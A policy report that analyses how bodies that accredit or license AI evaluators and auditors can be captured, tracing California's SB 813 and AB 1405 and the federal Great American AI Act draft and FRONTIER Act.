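# Capture risks in bodies that accredit AI evaluators and auditors

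## Who decides which organizations may test AI, and how that decision can be captured

An admitting body decides who may act as a recognized tester or auditor in a field. Many industries have one, and AI is now getting several because lawmakers have begun to rely on private organizations to examine AI systems. These organizations include AI evaluators, which test a model or system for capabilities, risks or safeguards, and AI auditors, which check whether a company's AI systems and procedures meet stated requirements. They usually examine developers, the companies that build AI models.

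In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law under which a qualified outsider must examine a model every year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. Other American laws and bills give that decision to a state agency, a state attorney general or the federal Department of Commerce, and call the approved outsiders independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Where no law assigns the decision, the developer makes it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that companies select.

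### The chain of roles

The rule-maker, usually a legislature, decides which systems need an outside examination and for which risks. The body that writes the criteria, often a standards organization, turns that decision into requirements that a tester can meet or fail. The accrediting body applies those requirements to applicants and draws up the list of approved testers. The tester then examines the model, and the tested company provides access and, in most current arrangements, pays for the work. Regulators, courts, insurers, customers and the public rely on the result and cannot repeat the work themselves.

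Kalkar and colleagues describe a longer version of this chain and want separate institutions to fill most of the roles, though they note that several of those institutions do not yet exist for AI. One organization can still hold two roles. For example, a state agency can both write the criteria and apply them.

How much hangs on the admitting body depends on what the government does for itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public bodies judge only the auditors. Under an arrangement of that second kind the admission decision is nearly all the public control there is. (Stein and colleagues mapped who does what; they did not measure which arrangement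 works better.)

Five words for official approval circulate in this field, and people use them loosely.

| Term | Who decides | What the decision establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | A testing, inspection or certification organization is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work |
| Certification | A certification organization | A product, person or management system meets a standard |
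| Designation | A government | An organization belongs on an official list, with or without prior accreditation |
| Licensing | A government, or a body acting with its authority | The holder may do work that the law forbids to others |
| Registration | The keeper of a register | An organization has put its name and the required particulars on record, which by itself shows little about its skill |

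Accreditation and certification often involve the same firm. For example, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that the accounting firm Aprio had won accreditation, which lets it certify others. The terms used in legislation can also mislead. An Ohio bill would create a "license" for independent verification organizations (IVOs), but because it is voluntary, it would work more like a designation. California adopted a designation for IVOs and a register for AI auditors in the same month.

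### What an admitting body can do

Besides admitting or refusing applicants, an admitting body commonly fills in the details of the criteria, limits what each organization may do, inspects its work, suspends or removes it, and hears appeals.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how several of these powers would work for AI. Admission would cover a defined kind of work, so an organization approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a company's cyber capabilities. The body would then re-examine some finished evaluations, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or there were credible complaints. It would set a deadline for correcting small faults, require new analysis or testing at the tester's expense when conclusions lacked support, and respond to serious or repeated faults by halting new assignments and reviewing the tester's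 listing. Each of these powers can also fail through disuse. If a body sets strict entry criteria but never inspects the organizations it admits, after a few years its list shows only which organizations once submitted good applications.

Mistakes in deciding who may test AI spread further than mistakes elsewhere in the process. A competent tester's error in one examination makes one report wrong, but if the admitting body lists an organization that cannot do the work, or that will not report bad news, every report from that organization is suspect. People who rely on those reports have little reason to check the organization themselves, since the list exists to spare them that work. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. At that rate, an unfit tester with four clients would produce sixteen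 reports in two years. Kalkar and colleagues add that unsupported findings can enter the shared evidence that other organizations and policymakers use. Wrongly refusing a capable tester also has wide effects, because that tester is missing from every examination it would have done.

### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a decision meant to serve the public is steadily bent towards the interests of those it is meant to control. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist Stigler (1971) made the classic argument that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has gone by that name ever since.

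Stigler's reasoning about entry applies directly to bodies that decide which organizations may test AI. He argued that an industry with influence over the state would want rules that keep newcomers out rather than cash, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash. He therefore expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

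Stigler tested the idea on occupational licensing, using the year in which each state first regulated entry to eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He predicted that larger and more urban occupations would be licensed sooner. The nine statistically significant coefficients all matched his prediction, but more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

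Stigler also argued that a small occupation serving a single industry with few employers should struggle to obtain licensing, because those employers can organize against it. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models are in much the same position, since they sell to a handful of developers. If he was right, they are unlikely to close the list of approved evaluators against the developers' wishes, and a closed list would most likely mean that developers or officials also wanted it closed.

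The sweeping version of Stigler's theory has not held up well. An essay for his article's fiftieth anniversary in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, calls Stigler's most famous sentence an overclaim. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its winners. Every rule has winners, so a search for them always succeeds. Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

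To show capture under this definition, one must first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong. One must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard may miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American examples but does not quite meet the standard, because proof of what the airlines did to bring about the policy remains elusive.

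The first step, identifying the public interest, is fairly easy for an admitting body. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statute, and a statute on testers usually states what they must be, such as expert or independent of the companies they test. A harder problem is that an admitting body deals with two industries. It controls the testers directly and the developers indirectly. Testers already on the list benefit from keeping it short, while developers benefit from a long list that includes cheap, accommodating testers. Both industries benefit from light inspection.

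Carpenter and Moss name two directions of capture. Entry-barrier capture keeps rivals out, while corrosive capture weakens rules or enforcement so that they cost the industry less. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation still does net good but less than it should. They suspect that weak capture is common. An accrediting body that admits a few undeserving organizations may still be much better than none, which is a reason to assess how badly it is captured before calling for its abolition.

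Take an imaginary agency whose statute requires testers to be financially independent of developers. It lists a firm that earns most of its income from one developer. That is a departure from the statute, but several histories could lie behind it:

- The agency misread the firm's accounts, and removes the firm once someone points this out. This is honest error.
- The agency has two employees and forty applications and takes every applicant's word about its income. This is a lack of resources, although it becomes something else if developers lobbied to keep the agency at two employees.
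- The agency invited comments in public, heard from developers, testers and critics alike, and explained why it would accept such firms for a limited period. This is ordinary consultation, even if the decision was a poor one.
- The developer pressed the agency in private to read "independent" loosely, the agency did so, and it has gone on doing so for similar firms. This meets the test for capture.

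The four can look alike from outside for a long time. They are even harder to tell apart because both a lenient list of evaluators and a restrictive one can have a legitimate explanation. In *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that demand for AI evaluators who meet the strictest independence rules could exceed supply, and that looser rules might increase the supply but make audits less effective. It also warned that credentials could artificially limit the supply if they are too stringent or too few people hold them.

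### Seven routes, and a disputed eighth

The influence itself can arrive in several ways.

1. Money from the listed or the tested: a body that lives on fees from testers, or on contributions from developers, loses income when it refuses or removes one of its payers.
2. Shared staff and careers: officials who came from a tester or developer, or hope to work for one next, have reason to avoid decisions that such an employer would resent.
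3. Control of the criteria: whoever drafts the requirements can fit them to the methods certain testers already use, or leave out what developers would rather not face, and the admitting body then applies them in good faith.
4. Dependence on the tested for access and knowledge: a body that cannot look at a model, or understand a method, without a developer's help has to keep that developer willing to help.
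5. Incumbents closing the list: testers who are already on it press for costlier or narrower entry conditions and so face fewer rivals.
6. Competition between admitting bodies to be lenient: where several bodies can grant the same status, applicants go to the easiest one and the strict ones lose business.
7. Political control: officials who appoint a body's head, set its budget or can abolish it may extract a listing or a removal that the published criteria would not support.

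Some of these have stronger support than others. Carpenter and Moss describe the sixth in banking, where banks have chosen their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. They also describe a harsher version of the second, in which an official wants to serve the public but gives in to an industry's threats of political or legal retaliation.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and the part each national institute played in three international testing exercises. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it relied on. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. The paper draws on the older idea of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure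 feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The study covers evaluators, but an admitting body without its own model access is probably in a weaker position, since it must judge a tester's work on evidence that the developer chose to release to the tester.

The incentive behind the fifth route is already visible in AI. In November 2026, after the White House and leading developers had agreed a voluntary accord on outside assessment, two people from the audit trade published calls for closer scrutiny of auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by rivals. Both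 articles may well be right that closer scrutiny would benefit the public. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, they establish only a motive for capture, and no list of approved organizations yet existed for anyone to close.

Political control fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture least well, because their definition centers on industries and a minister can seek to remove a critic from the list without industry backing. Political control still distorts the decision about who may test AI, but it requires different remedies. A fee structure that limits developers' influence does not prevent a hostile appointment. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, depending on circumstances, it may be wise to shield an admitting body from political shifts and from government limits on funding and pay.

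Whether a shared outlook among experts counts as an eighth route to capture is disputed. Kalkar and colleagues, citing Groves, Winecoff and Bogen's *Going pro?* (2025), describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva go further in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). They find "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers, who share friends, professional networks and similar schools of thought about which AI risks matter, and they fear a "monoculture". If an admitting body recruits its assessors from that pool, it may mistake agreement with the pool's views for competence and turn away people who study other harms, even without money or threats.

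The reply is that experts in a small field always have ties to one another. Someone able to judge a test for dangerous capabilities has very likely worked with people who build the kind of models being tested, so a rule against such ties would leave the judging to people who cannot do it. Shared views need not predetermine the results either, and Kalkar and colleagues themselves say that a neutral evaluator can have values and opinions about AI as long as these do not predetermine the findings. They also have a position in this argument. They want IVOs to look well beyond catastrophic risk, and two of them organize a project on testing AI in everyday use. A wider remit for IVOs would create demand for that kind of testing.

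Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if it harmed the public and firms had deliberately created it for their own gain. Friendships and similar opinions show neither, so the case against AI evaluators is unproven by that standard. It is still fair to worry about who writes the criteria and who sits on assessment panels. If an admitting body published its refusals with reasons, outsiders could check whether it kept rejecting applicants with sound methods but unfashionable views about risk.

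## California's state list of AI verifiers

In September 2026 California enacted Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which lets the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, has until January 1, 2028 to write the entry rules, so for now the bill's history reveals more than the agency's conduct. Over seventeen months, amendments moved the power to admit IVOs from the attorney general to a proposed commission and then to the agency, and changed the rules on ties to the AI industry.

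### Six versions of one bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a scheme for AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page in the news organization's legislative database, collects the bill's drafts, votes and committee analyses. The main versions differed as follows.

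| Version | Who admits | Rule on ties to industry | Weight in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | Applicants audit their own independence | Certification is a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney general | Attorney general also writes conflict-of-interest rules | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overturn |
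| January 5, 2026 | Eight-member commission | Commissioners may not work for AI companies or own their shares directly | None stated |
| July 2, 2026 | An agency, using a seven-member commission's criteria | AI businesses hold two commission seats | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| August 24, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | IVOs may not depend financially on the company they assess | Same |
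| August 26, 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | IVOs may take market-rate payment from the company they assess | Same |

Under the 2025 drafts, the private organizations, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", would have certified AI models and applications. Certification would have helped companies defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that brings a bill to a legislator, was Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. In April 2025, staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as having "hopes of becoming" one of the designated organizations. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

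That draft would have suited an early applicant, because the attorney general had to designate at least one organization and could not modify an applicant's plan. Each applicant would audit its own board and funding to show independence from the AI industry. Committee staff objected that the draft set no threshold for independence, and that organizations competing for developers' business would have an incentive to lower their standards. The committee still approved the bill 10–0, with an amendment that reduced the complete defense to a presumption. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill until January 2026.

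The January draft dropped the legal protection and gave the decision to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The governor would have chosen six of its eight members. They could not work for an AI developer or deployer during their term, and for a year after leaving they could not join an IVO or apply to become one. The governor could remove an appointee only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

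A rewrite on June 16 deleted all those restrictions. The commission now had seven seats: one for an AI business with more than 100 workers, one for an AI business with fewer, and one each for an academic who had researched AI safety, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The governor would appoint the first five. The commission would write "minimum compliance standards", based on state law, and tougher "advanced safety standards", which IVOs would apply.

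Encode, an AI advocacy group, asked for the legislature to share the appointments so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that amendments made in response gave the civil society appointment to the speaker of the Assembly and the workers' appointment to the Senate Rules Committee. The governor's share fell only from five seats to four because the same amendments replaced the president of the accountancy board with an accountant chosen by the governor.

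That replacement also gave industry another seat. The president of the accountancy board regulates accountants, whereas the new member would represent the accounting and auditing profession and have experience providing AI-related assurance. Counting the two seats for AI businesses, three of the seven would go to people from trades affected by the commission's criteria.

On August 5 the Assembly Appropriations Committee considered an estimate that the commission's ongoing costs would probably be tens of millions of dollars. The agency that was to house the commission was then five weeks old. On August 24 McNerney's amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and assigned what remained to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

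### What the agency must do

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text below an outdated summary that still describes the commission. By the 2028 deadline, the agency must decide what applicants must submit, what criteria they must meet and how it will suspend or remove an IVO. It must publish its requirements and criteria and revise them as the technology and professional practice change.

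Applicants will propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. In setting its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an IVO can assess AI risks and identify the metrics behind its assessment, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO is independent if it has no "operational or management dependence" on that company and is free of the company's control when reaching conclusions.

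An IVO may accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the results. Two days before the final amendments, the bill excluded any organization financially dependent on the company it assessed. A strict reading could have ruled out everyone who charges for an assessment, and the bill offered no other source of funding. The final wording fixes this but also drops the word "financial" from the independence test. An IVO could therefore earn most of its income from one developer and still pass if the agency believed the relationship did not affect the IVO's judgment.

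The ban on payment for results also leaves developers with a good deal of leverage. A developer that dislikes one report can hire a different IVO the following year. Where a few developers buy most of the work, they have considerable influence over the market rate. The statutory criteria are only a minimum, so the agency could reduce this leverage by capping the share of income an IVO may earn from one client. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, had proposed in June that government or pooled funding be used to keep evaluators financially independent of any single developer.

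The procedures for removing an IVO must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds are sensible, but the agency may struggle to find out when they apply. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes to its application, and changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

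The enacted law does not require these annual reports to contain any findings. The January draft would have required aggregated assessment results, which could have alerted the state to an IVO that passed every client. The law also has no explicit provision for inspections, so the agency will have to develop its own checks or rely on complaints.

Unlike the earlier drafts, the act does not expressly require the agency to designate anyone, and designations do not expire after three years. It also omits the power to charge applicants and IVOs fees. This removes the influence that comes with fees, but the act provides no money for the work, so the agency may lack the staff to check what applicants tell it.

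The agency will also have to decide whether a specialist in testing models, with no experience of auditing company controls, can join the list. The act classes an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", which it defines as someone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. But it also says that an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. Anthropic's letter of support described IVOs differently, as organizations with the technical ability to assess the advanced models themselves. A narrow reading of the act would favor accounting and compliance firms, while a broad one would let in the evaluators Anthropic described.

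A place on the list has limited legal value for now. No company has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit of the system against a standard "identified" under the act is relevant but does not decide the case. The list will matter more if customers, insurers or later laws require a designated assessor.

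### The register of AI auditors

On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the governor's office (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill's original design, in which auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency before doing any AI audit required by state law. They would pay a fee no higher than the cost of running the system and submit their contact details, credentials, operating procedures and the types of AI they planned to audit. The agency would publish this information and let people report misconduct, but it would not test the auditors' competence.

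Enrollment in this kind of register offers little opportunity for capture, because everyone who submits the required information gets in. The risk is that customers mistake enrollment for approval. The agency could also mishandle complaints, although the committee's amendments would have required it to share misconduct reports with other state agencies when needed for enforcement.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 had more specific conflict-of-interest rules than SB 813 does. Auditors could not have a financial interest in a company they audited, apart from payment for the audit. They could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months, or take a job there for twelve months after the audit. SB 813 leaves the agency to decide whether IVOs need similar waiting periods. Weaker rules for IVOs would be odd, because the state vouches for them but only registers auditors under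 AB 1405.

### Whether anyone captured the bill

The most obvious capture risk involves Fathom, which sponsored a bill creating an official status that it hoped to obtain. Early drafts would have given holders of that status a steady source of customers and considerable freedom to set their own rules. Fathom also had reason to want few competitors. If the 2025 text had become law and the attorney general had designated Fathom, there would have been serious grounds to suspect capture.

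The final act gives Fathom much less. It drops the legal protection that would have attracted developers, the duty to designate at least one organization, and the ban on changing an applicant's plan. Fathom supported the final version anyway. It may still apply, but the agency has yet to write the criteria, and other applicants can also meet them. Fathom's involvement shows a clear interest in the outcome, so the agency should take particular care if it applies, but the enacted text does not favor it over other applicants.

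The case against the AI industry as a whole is harder to assess. In April 2025 TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill might underrepresent industry. Fourteen months later the bill reserved two commission seats for AI businesses and no longer barred commissioners from working for AI companies or owning their shares. The California Chamber of Commerce then argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every sector that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice, comment and judicial review. By late August the bill no longer included the commission. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying.

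It is also consistent with ordinary legislative bargaining. Consumer lawyers and advocacy groups objected to the legal protection for developers, and McNerney removed it. Encode asked for shared appointments and got them. The commission was expensive, and the Department of Technology warned that its work would overlap with the department's duties under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Any of these objections could have led McNerney to drop the commission. Capture therefore remains unproven by the standard of Carpenter and Moss.

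Removing the commission may not have been a net gain for industry. AI businesses lost two votes on a body that would have shaped the entry criteria. The state, however, lost the power to write the standards that IVOs would apply, so IVOs can now bring their own methods and the agency has no official standard to compare them with. The loss of state standards probably matters more, because a tester that chooses its own methods has more room to please its clients. But a commission with three interested members out of seven might have produced weak standards and given them the state's authority.

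Industry still has a guaranteed way to influence the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Requiring competitors should make it harder for one developer to shape the criteria around its own practices, but it offers less protection where all developers want the same thing, such as cheaper assessments or less access for outsiders. Consumer, labor and civil society groups have no guaranteed place in the working groups, and the agency need only consult them "as appropriate". Two of the commission's seats would have gone to civil society and workers. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, which will give outsiders some chance to see what the companies asked for.

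Removing the commission also undid the change that Encode had won. The Government Operations Agency is part of the executive branch and answers to the governor, so the legislature no longer appoints anyone who takes part in the decision. A governor who wanted to keep a critic of a favored company off the list would have fewer people to persuade. The annual reports give legislators information about IVOs already on the list, but legislators have no say in which ones the agency admits.

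Developers were divided on the final bill, so it is difficult to say that the legislature adopted or rejected a single industry position. Anthropic supported the bill, as did Encode and Fathom. The only opponent listed in the Senate's final analysis was the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. Membership does not show that OpenAI shared the BSA's objection, and OpenAI had publicly supported Illinois's plan for compulsory audits.

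### Should the state rely on existing accreditation?

In a letter the day after the commission's removal, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed that change but argued that the criteria for IVOs were insufficient. The bill did not require minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognized system, or independent validation of an applicant's methods. Customers, courts and the public would still give weight to a state designation. BSA feared that organizations of very different quality would receive the same official status.

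It also considered the scheme premature. It believed lawmakers should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating a system for approving verifiers. In its view, California should build on international standards and accreditation so that companies do not face different rules in every state.

The final amendments came a day after BSA's letter and tightened the bill somewhat. The agency must now consider whether an IVO meets the listed criteria, rather than only whether it is capable of meeting them. Applicants must supply documents that let the agency check their claims, and a material misrepresentation in an application counts towards removal. The act includes none of the four requirements that BSA had found missing, and BSA remained opposed.

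A reasonable reply to the charge that the list is premature is that California may never identify qualified auditors or require audits if it waits for each before doing the other. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that business groups had opposed earlier audit proposals partly because nobody had settled who was qualified to audit AI. When BSA raised similar concerns about AB 1405 in 2025, committee staff agreed that the field was young but replied that AI audit firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and that companies' tests of their own systems were equally unregulated.

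The complaint about thin criteria is stronger, but the agency can address it. The act requires the agency to consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them. The agency could make accreditation a condition of designation or accept it as evidence of competence. Leaving such details out of the statute also makes them easier to update.

BSA's four proposed requirements differ in how likely they are to keep newcomers off the list. A new organization can pass independent validation of its methods, which checks whether its tests work. A minimum level of experience would favor established firms in a field where few organizations have a long record. EY could benefit from such a rule, but that alone is not evidence of why BSA proposed it. The agency would do better to test applicants' skill with a trial assessment than to count their years in business.

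Courts may consider an audit carried out under an "identified" standard, but the act does not specify who identifies standards or how. BSA raised this problem, and the final amendments did not fix it. If the working groups' suggestions gain legal significance without a formal decision, their members will have more influence than an advisory role implies. BSA also worried that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. It asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish fault, but the enacted text does not include one.

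### Connecticut, Ohio and recognition across state lines

Other states are considering their own arrangements. In its letter opposing SB 813, TechNet cited a pilot program in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio's House Bill 628, and warned that developers could face conflicting sets of best practices. The approaches carry different risks for admission. A pilot gives a state a chance to revise its criteria before making them permanent, but the first organizations admitted may gain experience that gives them an advantage under later criteria. Ohio's voluntary license, like California's designation, would matter mainly to the extent that customers or courts gave it weight.

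Fathom sees the spread of such schemes as an advantage. In a letter supporting an earlier version of SB 813, it compared IVOs to professions whose licenses other states recognize, and suggested that the model could create "a de facto national standard" without federal action. Recognition would spare a competent IVO from applying separately in every state. It would also let an organization get approved in the most lenient state whose approvals California accepts, so Californians would be only as well protected as that state's criteria allowed. SB 813 does not require California to recognize other states' IVOs. If the agency chooses to do so, a common accreditation requirement like the one BSA favors would at least set a minimum that applicants could not avoid by applying in another state.

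## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the international network of AI institutes

In 2026, members of Congress published two proposals for a federal list of AI testers, which would avoid differences between states. Both would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and require the largest developers to hire one. The earlier proposal assigns the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own AI testing body. CAISI does not approve outside testers today, so it has no list that anyone could try to influence. But a federal licensing office would answer to the same officials as CAISI, so CAISI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what such an office could expect.

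### CAISI's place in government

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It evaluates advanced models, largely with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the proposals in Congress predate that change.

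The law does little to stop an administration from dismissing CAISI's director, cutting the center's budget or giving it instructions. No statute created the center. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as the creation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and a secretary can usually reorganize or close an office that a secretary set up. The director has no fixed term and no statutory protection against dismissal. Civil service rules protect career employees' jobs but do not stop a superior from overruling them.

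The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story describes CAISI as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but any independence it has is a matter of custom.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director or findings.

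### Two proposals for a federal license

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both licensing proposals. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have CAISI's director administer the whole IVO system. The director's duties would include "licensing, and periodically relicensing" IVOs, setting their qualifications, reading their reports, and "suspending, revoking, or otherwise disciplining" those that broke the rules.

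The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also called the FRONTIER AI Act, followed in July. The bill would move these powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It became H.R. 9925 on July 23 and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI's director | Under Secretary for AI Security |
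| Who appoints that official | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Limits on dismissing that official | None | None |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers | No sum authorized; developers pay a registration fee |
| License renewal | "Periodically", at no stated interval | No provision |
| Appeal for an IVO that loses its license | No provision | No provision |
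| Expiry of the scheme | Three years after enactment | None |

The two texts have almost the same conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and revenue, and audit their own personnel and leadership, to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The licensing official could approve only applicants that had "demonstrated" this independence. The federal test is stricter on paper than California's, which concerns only the company under assessment. But developers hire the IVOs, so a literal reading of the federal test could disqualify an evaluator that works only for AI companies, a problem California removed from its own bill. The official would have to decide how much independence is "adequate", and developers and testers would both have reason to lobby over that decision.

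As written, the rules on revoking a license give the official less discretion. The official must revoke a license on finding that an IVO's plan is "materially misleading or inaccurate", that a material change has compromised the IVO's independence from the industry, or that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". The official must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.

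The June draft made no exception to this last ground, so an IVO could have lost its license because a developer ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act exempts an IVO that reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections. It also drops a catch-all ground for revocation, but both lists begin with "including", so regulations could add more grounds.

The change of licensing office may not have been an improvement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary, and that CAISI appears nowhere in the bill. This would be the only Under Secretary of Commerce who doesn't need Senate confirmation. The office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, with no special authority to hire technical staff. The post predicts that the office will be "unprepared" and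 "underpowered", though amendments could still fix this.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill and argues that Congress should let Commerce set the licensing criteria so that they can change as AI and testing methods do. That is a fair point, since an AI test can become useless within months. Making the criteria easy to update also makes them easy to weaken, but the bill would require Commerce to adopt its rules through the usual federal procedure of public notice and comment. A developer that wanted a weaker definition of independence would at least face public objections. The procedure would not cover decisions on individual applicants.

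The bill protects developers from the government much better than it protects testers. The Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could then get a hearing within about a month, see the information behind the order and require the Secretary to support it with adequate evidence. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days. The bill gives none of these protections to an IVO that loses its license. Federal administrative law would give the IVO some protection, but Commerce would not have to notify Congress or publish its reasons.

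Both proposals also give IVOs a strong incentive to follow the guidance of the official who licenses them. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless it had committed willful misconduct. An IVO that had met its legal obligations and followed the official's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The incentive would therefore extend even to recommendations that the official issued without public comment.

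Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on barriers to entering the IVO market and on IVOs' independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal that incumbents had kept new entrants off the list or that developers had filled it with friendly firms. They would not have to cover IVOs' independence from the administration. The bill would also block states from imposing their own audit duties on developers in this area, so a tester that Commerce rejected would have few other ways into the market for mandatory audits.

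### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. An Associated Press story published by ABC News reports that the government fired the new director within days, but the story gives no name or reason. Other press reports attributed the dismissal to Burns's earlier work at Anthropic.

If those reports are right, a conflict of interest could explain the dismissal, since Burns, a former Anthropic employee, would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic and its rivals. But Burns's employment history was already known, and the usual remedy is to keep the official out of decisions about the former employer. The administration could also have dismissed Burns because it objected to Anthropic itself. Without an official explanation, outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind the dismissal, or whether someone had failed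 to vet the appointment.

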